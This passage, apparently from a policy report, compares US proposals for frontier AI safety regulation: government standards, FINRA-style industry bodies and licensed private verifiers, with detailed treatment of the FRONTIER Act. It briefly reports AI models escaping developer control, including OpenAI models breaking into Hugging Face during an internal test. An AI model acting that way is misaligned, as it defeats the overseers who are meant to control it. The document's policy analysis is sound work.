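The signatories were a varied group that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The individuals who signed included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act; Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; Girish Sastry of Guidelight; and the AI researcher Alexander Turner.

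The letter argues mainly from experience, citing the summer's incidents with AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts, and companies' incomplete disclosure of cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. These are good reasons to want outside inspection, but they are weaker evidence about who should write the standards, since a developer can break a government's rules as well as its own. The letter does not specify which agency would set the standards or how much risk it should allow, which probably made it easier for so many different groups to sign.

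### What the public wants

Polls suggest that Americans want safety rules, but they provide little evidence about who Americans think should write them. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Wiblin doesn't name a pollster, so these figures deserve some caution. Someone who wants to keep safety rules could also be content with California's law, under which developers write most of the rules.

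AI also mattered to voters in the November 2026 congressional elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters called them a "crucial or major factor".

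But that question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so much of the feeling may have been about electricity and local building rather than dangerous models.

### Anthropic's framework

Proposals for government standards differ in how much they leave to officials. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft design before passengers fly in it. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that gives officials less to do.

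The proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Each company would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research that makes the other three worse. It would also write its own safety framework and publish a risk report every six months.

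At least one independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and publish a review of its risk report, including any disagreement about the overall level of risk. The agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random to stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

Anthropic lists options that lawmakers could combine to create a power to block releases. In one version, the agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

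One suggested limit would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, and another would make it go to court. With both in place, an official convinced that a model was dangerous could not act until the developer or an evaluator agreed, or somebody broke a procedural rule. This would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would move the judgement about acceptable risk to private evaluators.

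Anthropic's later draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (a Reuters account of Politico's reporting), is narrower still. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

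### The American AI Security Act and other proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Before releasing a model or a substantially modified version, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

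The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing its model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

This bill gives officials far more control than Anthropic's framework does, but only at release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review before release would have come too late to prevent that.

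Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework comes closest to having officials write a standard in advance. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and before a release, independent auditors would verify that developers had met the standards.

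The table shows who would make each of the seven decisions.

| Decision | Anthropic, June 2026 | American AI Security Act | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the standard covers | Congress, with an annual agency review | Congress and the Commerce Department | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Acceptable risk | Developer and evaluator | Officials, in effect model by model | NIST |
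| Thresholds | Developer | Officials | NIST |
| Tests | Developer and evaluator | NSA, in addition to the developer's own | Government and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer, then NSA recommendations | NIST standards |
| Judge of compliance | Evaluator, then agency | NSA | Independent auditors |
| Power to stop a release | Agency, possibly only through a court | NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Audit before release |

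Other bills focus on a single decision, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department use test results to inform standards and licensing procedures. It also calls for options that include "potential nationalization", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced another House proposal, still an outline, on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

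Supporters also disagree about who should inspect first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* would start with government inspectors, because no private market for this work exists yet, and gradually hand the job to approved private firms. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and let a government body supplement or replace them later. Both agree that few private evaluators are ready, so the main question is whether the government could be ready sooner.

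### The cost of waiting for approval

Critics object that licences and reviews slow down useful technology. A hospital that has to wait two months for a better diagnostic model loses the model's benefits for those months, even if nobody measures the loss. In the worked example, the right rule saves society $16 million. If the benefits lost to delay exceed that, the rule does more harm than good.

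Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The deadline supports this claim, because no review could delay a model by more than about two months. But the bill also requires a review after each substantial modification. A developer that made four such changes a year could spend 120 days waiting, even without extensions, unless it submitted each version while finishing its own tests. If the NSA fell behind, a dangerous model could be released before its review was complete.

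Beier and MacCarthy (2026) reply more ambitiously in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans distrust AI, and that legislation could restore their trust and so help the technology flourish. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which may hesitate to buy a product that no outsider has examined. It is less plausible for consumers, who already use AI widely without such a law.

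Supporters can also point to the harm done by past delays. The Los Angeles Times notes that doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-nineteenth century, but that the federal government began overseeing coal dust only in 1969. Regulation nearly always comes after the damage, and frontier AI might do damage that nobody can repair. This supports acting early on catastrophic risks, but the first rules may not be good, and Anderljung and colleagues warned against overregulation as well as against moving too slowly.

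A government could also reward safety without requiring a licence. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to pass a security review to win federal contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A company that failed could still sell to everyone else, so this would slow the technology less than a licence requirement but protect the public less. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office.

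### The 46 percent model under government standards

The hypothetical developer's model scored 46 percent, below the 50 percent threshold, but it might have scored 64 percent with a longer time limit. No federal law lets an official act on that difference, but the proposals would allow it.

Under Anthropic's framework, an independent evaluator could examine the model, notice the short time limit and publish its disagreement with the company. But the evaluator reviews risk reports that come out every six months, so it might not do this until after the release. The agency could then act if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it might have no grounds to if the evaluator concluded only that the test was poor. Under the later draft bill, a judge would need evidence of imminent, large-scale harm, and 64 percent on a simulated test probably wouldn't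 be enough.

Under the American AI Security Act, the company's threshold would matter much less. The NSA could run its own tests with more time and better tools. If the company submitted the model on 1 November, the NSA would have until 1 December, or until 31 December with an extension. It might recommend that only vetted customers get the hacking functions, and the company would generally have to comply before release. But the company wouldn't know in advance what result the NSA would accept.

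Under Cantwell's framework, NIST might have published a standard test with a generous time limit and required stronger safeguards for any model that completed 40 percent of it. The developer could then have known the requirement in advance and started on those safeguards months earlier. But if NIST had copied the industry's short time limit and set the threshold at 50 percent, the model would have met a federal standard without stronger safeguards.

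## The case for an industry body that writes rules under federal supervision

Some people want the industry to draft a safety standard that the government makes compulsory for every developer. They propose a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a federally supervised industry body to write safety rules for frontier AI. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that this body would use the developers' knowledge without letting any one of them skip a costly precaution. A statute could also let rivals agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

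### How FINRA works

Most of these proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but a brokerage firm can't trade securities without joining. It has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the budget of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

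FINRA's staff draft the rules, and the SEC has final authority over them. According to Thomas, a minor change takes effect on publication and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it, while a major revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them from the business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

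FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The public majority is thin, because industry governors who vote together need only one public governor to tie a vote and two to win it.

FINRA mostly regulates how brokers behave and does little to vet particular investments before they go on sale, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out. The proposed AI bodies, by contrast, would spend much of their time examining products before release.

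### Four designs for AI

Thomas published a more detailed design in July 2026 that changed several parts of his April proposal. In April he wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, and give every member firm a board seat. By July he wanted developers to elect a limited number of governors, to make it harder for a single firm to push through a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber the developers' governors by two or three.

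A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas expects this to produce governors the industry respects. It would also let the industry governors reject anyone they expected to be strict.

Thomas worries that such a body would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. Under his proposal, the supervising agency could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body's examiners would review each model from the choice of training data through monitoring after release. Models that a developer used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. That requirement could have covered the kind of internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the agency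 would handle suspensions and large fines.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than the civil service pays. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million. That would pay for 100 such engineers and leave half the money for running tests.

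Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that would start with less power. At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework, and attest to this before releasing a materially new model. The FARO would adopt technical standards later, and auditors could then test models against them. Until then, each developer would choose its own thresholds, as it does under California's law.

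Under Google's proposal, auditors would review predefined sets of documents, and a company could respond to their findings before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO confidentially. Confidentiality makes sense when the report describes how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it would also hide ordinary negligence from customers.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for such a body on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. Hassabis would put independent technical experts on the board. Thomas doubts that board members need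 to be eminent scientists, because they would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff did the technical work.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. In June, federal export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its models at the government's request. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the plan aimed to make oversight more predictable and to let AI companies and Wall Street firms help set the standards.

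| | Thomas, July 2026 | Google, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | Plan linked to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers of models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Developers of frontier models, with 10^26 operations as a first test | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Not settled in July |
| Board | Independent majority; developers elect the rest | Independent directors and industry representatives | Independent technical experts | Not public |
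| Rulemaking | Staff draft, board and agency approve; agency can step in | Developers' own frameworks first, FARO standards later | Body develops tests with government agencies and national laboratories | AI and financial firms help set standards |
| Enforcement | Inspections and light penalties; agency suspends and fines | Attestation before release and annual audits | Review before release, later compulsory | Unclear |
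| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Industry | Unclear |
| Supervisor | An agency built from CAISI | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal government | SEC |

### Where the plan stands

The administration's plan seems to have lost momentum since the summer. Officials presented it to Trump and the leading developers in mid-August. Zuckerberg then told Trump that he opposed it, although one person briefed on the call told Politico that Zuckerberg mainly wanted any appointees to share Trump's light-touch approach.

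By early September the White House was also considering a voluntary scheme modelled on the film industry's ratings, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing Politico, reports that the investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had suggested it with Elon Musk's support. Musk had praised Hassabis's plan in July.

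The White House accord of 29 September created no common regulator. Days later, Bessent himself told Axios that the labs should regulate themselves, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent now sits on the force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Its leader, Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and used to chair the SEC, so he knows FINRA well.

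The group must report within 120 days, by the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Clayton says it is considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Such reporting could be required without an industry body. In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had "floated".

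Only Congress can make membership compulsory, and the November elections probably made that less likely. Democrats won both houses, and Senator Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write the standards. As an interim step, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then choose to buy only from developers that followed the resulting standards.

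### Stockbrokers, power grids and nuclear plants

Stockbrokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision for longer than any other group cited in these proposals, and federal control has grown over that time. According to the Cato Institute, a 1934 law let stock exchanges govern themselves, with the SEC ready to intervene. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, compared its power to a loaded shotgun kept "behind the door". Congress soon extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

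In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power because self-regulation had left gaps. For example, members of the New York Stock Exchange had charged fixed commissions since 1792, which protected their income at their customers' expense. The SEC ended this practice in May 1975. Congress subjected more of the private bodies' rules and penalties to federal review, and made it easier for the SEC to change their rules or enforce the law directly.

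Scandals continued. In 1994, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, and the dealers earned that gap. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud.

Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly judged that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC has a stake in that judgment, since it might have to do FINRA's work if it decided otherwise.

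The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the high-voltage power grid stable. Utilities set up its forerunner in 1968, after a large blackout, and followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found violations of those standards. Congress provided for binding standards in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas notes that FERC can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

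Even with binding powers, NERC has sometimes been slow. After freezing weather caused outages in Texas in 2011, it published voluntary advice on preparing power plants for winter. A worse freeze in February 2021 left millions of Texans without power, and the first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023. NERC had the expertise to write such rules in 2011, but its members would have had to pay for the precautions. An AI body might be slow for the same reason, although its supporters expect the industry's expertise to help it write rules quickly.

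The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better reputation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. The industry set up INPO that December. INPO's teams of experienced engineers inspect plants and report privately to the companies that run them.

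No government agency supervises INPO, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises its members and can shut their plants. That power mattered at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO had criticised management for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and senior executives left.

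No American reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after that accident, so INPO deserves only part of the credit.

### What AI has in common with them

Like nuclear companies, AI developers fear that one company's accident will damage the whole industry. If a model took down a power grid, every developer would probably face severe restrictions, so each company has a reason to want its rivals inspected.

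But nuclear utilities had much less to lose by helping one another than AI developers do. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers when it taught a company in Florida to run a reactor safely. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. An engineer on loan from one could learn commercially valuable information while inspecting the other, so a developer might hide its best work from inspectors.

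Thomas expects the body to have perhaps a dozen members, and a supervisor can follow a dozen companies far more closely than 3,000. But each member would also be much more powerful than a typical stockbroker. If four large developers agreed on a lenient rule, few other members would have the expertise to oppose them.

FINRA also rests on nearly a century of securities law, which Congress wrote and the SEC enforces. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI. For this reason, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulation should have only a narrow role. Congress could pass such a law and create the body at the same time. It would then have to decide how much risk to accept, or leave that decision to the body's board.

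Tests of frontier models are also less reliable than measurements of a reactor's temperature or a power line's load. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and recommend certifying a developer's testing and monitoring process instead of a single score. Oversight of AI developers also raises security problems that a stockbroker's records rarely do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would have to be secret.

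### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts don't allow Congress to give a private body the power to coerce people unless public officials keep the final authority. Government approval of the body's rules is meant to satisfy this requirement. FINRA, for example, can draft a rule, but the SEC decides whether it becomes binding, so a public official is answerable for it.

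The approval has to be more than a formality. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that regulates horse racing, because its government supervisor had too little power over the rules. Congress amended the law the next month so that the supervisor could change the rules. Thomas would also let his agency edit rules, but only within the subjects Congress had assigned to the industry body, and with court review of disputes.

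Punishment raises a similar problem. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, an appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business. An AI body that could revoke a developer's permission to release models would have similar power.

The Cato Institute concludes that this weakens the case for copying FINRA. Courts may strike down a body that the government supervises loosely, and close supervision causes the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

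That objection is strongest when the body wants to block a release or expel a member. It is much weaker for routine test updates, because FINRA can already make minor changes immediately and let the SEC review them afterwards. Cato similarly recommends fast procedures for technical standards and prompt agency review of anything that keeps a company out of the market.

Cato would also replace the single body with several smaller ones. One for cyber risks might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define frontier models and set minimum requirements for the tests. Each supervisor would know its subject, and no private body would control the whole industry. But a frontier model can both write malware and answer questions about biological viruses, so its developer might need several approvals for one release. It is also unclear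 which agency would take charge of a model that evades its developer's control.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, makes a more radical objection. Its paper *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan 2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant executive power to be appointed in certain ways, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's officials enforce federal law without being appointed in any of these ways. SEC approval of their rules wouldn't fix this, because the objection is to how the officials are chosen.

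If courts accepted this argument, the ruling would disrupt stockbroking long before it affected AI. Congress could also avoid the problem by having the AI agency appoint the industry body's board. It used a similar design for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees auditors and whose members the SEC appoints. The Supreme Court accepted that method of appointment in 2010. Thomas relies on a private board to keep the rules independent of whichever president controls the agency, and this change would weaken that independence.

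Other critics focus on who pays. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the banks whose products they rated. They would let industry pay for testing equipment but use only neutral money to write the standards. Thomas's levy gives any single developer less influence over the budget, although the largest developers buy the most computing power.

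Congress could also give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. Thomas admits this but says Congress has never given a government regulator all three. Bank regulators come fairly close. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, is funded by bank fees and sets its own pay scale. It doesn't pay anyone $1 million a year, though, so the argument for a private body depends heavily on whether good testers would work for less.

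### The 46 percent model under an industry body

The hypothetical developer's model scored 46 percent on its break-in test, just under the 50 percent threshold, but would have scored 64 percent with more time.

Google's FARO might change nothing in its first years. The company would attest that it had followed its framework, because 46 is below 50. Its annual auditor would mainly check whether it had run the promised test. The body Hassabis proposed could run its own test with more time and find the problem within 30 days, but the company could decline to submit the model while the scheme was voluntary.

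Thomas's body would have a better chance of catching the problem in advance. Engineers on loan from several developers would help write its standard test, and they would know that a short time limit understates what a model can do. Suppose they chose the longer limit and the board set the threshold at 50 percent. The model would score 64 percent, and the company would have to run further tests and perhaps add safeguards before release. If it released the model anyway, it could face a fine or a suspension. After the *Alpine* ruling, a suspension might have to wait for the agency's review.

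But the board might not choose 50. Suppose three rival developers have models that score between 55 and 60 on the longer test. All four companies could release their models without extra work if the threshold were 65. On a board like FINRA's, the ten industry governors would need only two public governors to agree with them. The supervising agency could reject the rule and impose a stricter one, but it would have to understand why 65 was too lenient, and most of the engineers who could explain that would work for the members.

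## The case for licensed private verifiers and insurers

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar at Johns Hopkins University, would rather have several private organisations compete to write the rules than have one industry body write them for every developer. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied this idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In a regulatory market, the government chooses the result it wants, for instance that no released model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Private regulators then design tests and rules to achieve it. The government licenses the regulators whose plans look good enough, and every developer has to hire one. If a regulator's clients keep failing to achieve the result, the government can revoke its licence.

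American proposals usually call such a body an independent verification organisation, or verifier for short. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning. Like advocates of self-regulation, supporters doubt that officials know enough or move fast enough. They expect verifiers to work closer to the technology and to compete for business. A verifier that could settle in three days what takes its rivals three weeks would win customers, so verifiers would have a reason to invest in better tests. A verifier's bad test would also affect only its own clients, while a bad federal test would affect every developer.

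It is hard for a government to measure how well private verifiers prevent AI catastrophes. It could judge private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. But if an AI verifier did its job so badly that its clients together ran a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years passing without one. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped they would provide.

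### Legal protection as a reward

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a voluntary version that year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer certified by a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation.

This avoids forcing anyone to take part, but victims lose their right to sue. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how strict the certification requirements are. In the economic model from the section on government standards, a developer that bears 60 percent of the harm it causes chooses a safety level of 0.3. Suppose certification cuts its share of the harm back to 20 percent.

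| | Safety level | Developer's own cost ($m) | Society's total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.3 | 51 | 79 |
| Strict certificate | 0.5 | 35 | 75 |
| Lenient certificate | 0.2 | 20 | 84 |

The strict and lenient certificates both save the developer money. The strict one also makes society better off, but the lenient one leaves society worse off than lawsuits alone would. A developer that can choose its verifier will prefer the lenient verifier.

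Fathom backed SB 813, a California bill to shield developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session, but Gizmodo reported that the governor signed it on 9 September. It would be unwise to treat it as law without checking California's official record.

Connecticut has gone further than other states, according to AI Frontiers. Its spring 2026 AI law creates a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it. That is safer than full protection, because a judge could still hold a developer responsible if its verifier had been too lenient. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the idea.

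### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026 as the successor to their Great American AI Act draft. Like Hadfield, they would require verification, and they would not give developers legal protection in return. The table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
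| Whom the standard covers | Congress; a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can raise the cut-offs |
| Acceptable risk | Congress defines it and the verifier applies it |
| Thresholds | Developer, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Tests | Developer; verifier proposes its own benchmarks for the Under Secretary's approval |
| Safeguards | Developer, after the verifier's recommendations |
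| Judge of compliance | Annual auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework; verifier judges whether its measures are adequate |
| Penalties and power to stop a release | Courts can impose up to $1 million per violation per day; Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders |

Only a "very large" developer would need a verifier, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $5 billion over the past three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in that time. Probably fewer than ten companies qualify. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods put a dangerous model below them, only Congress could extend the requirement to cover it.

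The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These could considerably affect the developer's thresholds, for instance by requiring a safety margin. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must meet these minimums. But the penalties apply to violations of the part of the bill that requires developers to write a framework, and that part doesn't mention the minimums. A developer could use this gap to contest a fine.

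To get a licence, a verifier would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, along with a plan for keeping them current. The Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate, so an official would have final approval of the tests without having to design them.

Verifiers would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. At least every six months, they would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording before an official saw the report. They would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, so they might have scrutinized the test behind the Hugging Face break-in.

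Under the bill, the duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on work. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the first licence followed that December, verification would become compulsory in December 2028. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never start.

The bill impressed many AI policy specialists. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published the quotation in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that leaves out opponents. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supported the bill but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

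### When benefits outweigh risks

The verifier would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This improves on California's law in one respect, because it requires someone to consider how likely a disaster is. It also keeps a verifier from rejecting a very useful model over a trivial risk.

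But it compares only total benefits with total risk, so a developer could pass without adding a safeguard that would be worth its cost. In the economic model, a developer at a safety level of 0.1 causes $90 million in expected harm. If its models brought society $200 million in benefits, the developer would pass, even though moving to 0.5 would save society $16 million. Congress could fix this by also requiring every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

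The definition also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. A model worth $1 trillion to society could carry a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe and still pass, because the expected loss is only $500 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if most of the benefits went to others. The definition doesn't limit the size of the catastrophe or account for who bears it.

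Estimating the benefits would be hard too. An expert in computer security can test how well a model hacks but has no special ability to forecast its value to medicine. The verifier would probably start from the developer's forecast, and developers tend to be optimistic about their products.

### Corrections and emergency orders

If a verifier found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The verifier would then have a week to say whether it considered that response enough, and the Under Secretary would receive the result within 30 days of the original report.

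The bill doesn't plainly require the developer to make the correction. It penalises a developer that fails to respond or makes a material misrepresentation, but a developer could respond on time with an inadequate plan. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close the gap. Fathom (2026) praised the bill but wanted the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

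The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a referral. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

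This power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary could therefore argue for suspending any model with a material chance of causing catastrophe, though a court might read "imminent" as a limit. The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model on this ground, unless those laws expressly allowed it.

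On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It revisits two of the weakest points in the July version, the assignment of evaluators and the power to order corrections. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also leave stricter state laws in place. Much depends on the wording, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that no bill text had been released.

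Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September he hoped for a committee hearing in November. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why a hired verifier might be lenient

Under the July bill, a developer hires its own verifier, so it can choose one that is easy to please. AI Frontiers considers this the main flaw in private verification. With fewer than ten possible customers, a verifier could lose much of its income by upsetting one.

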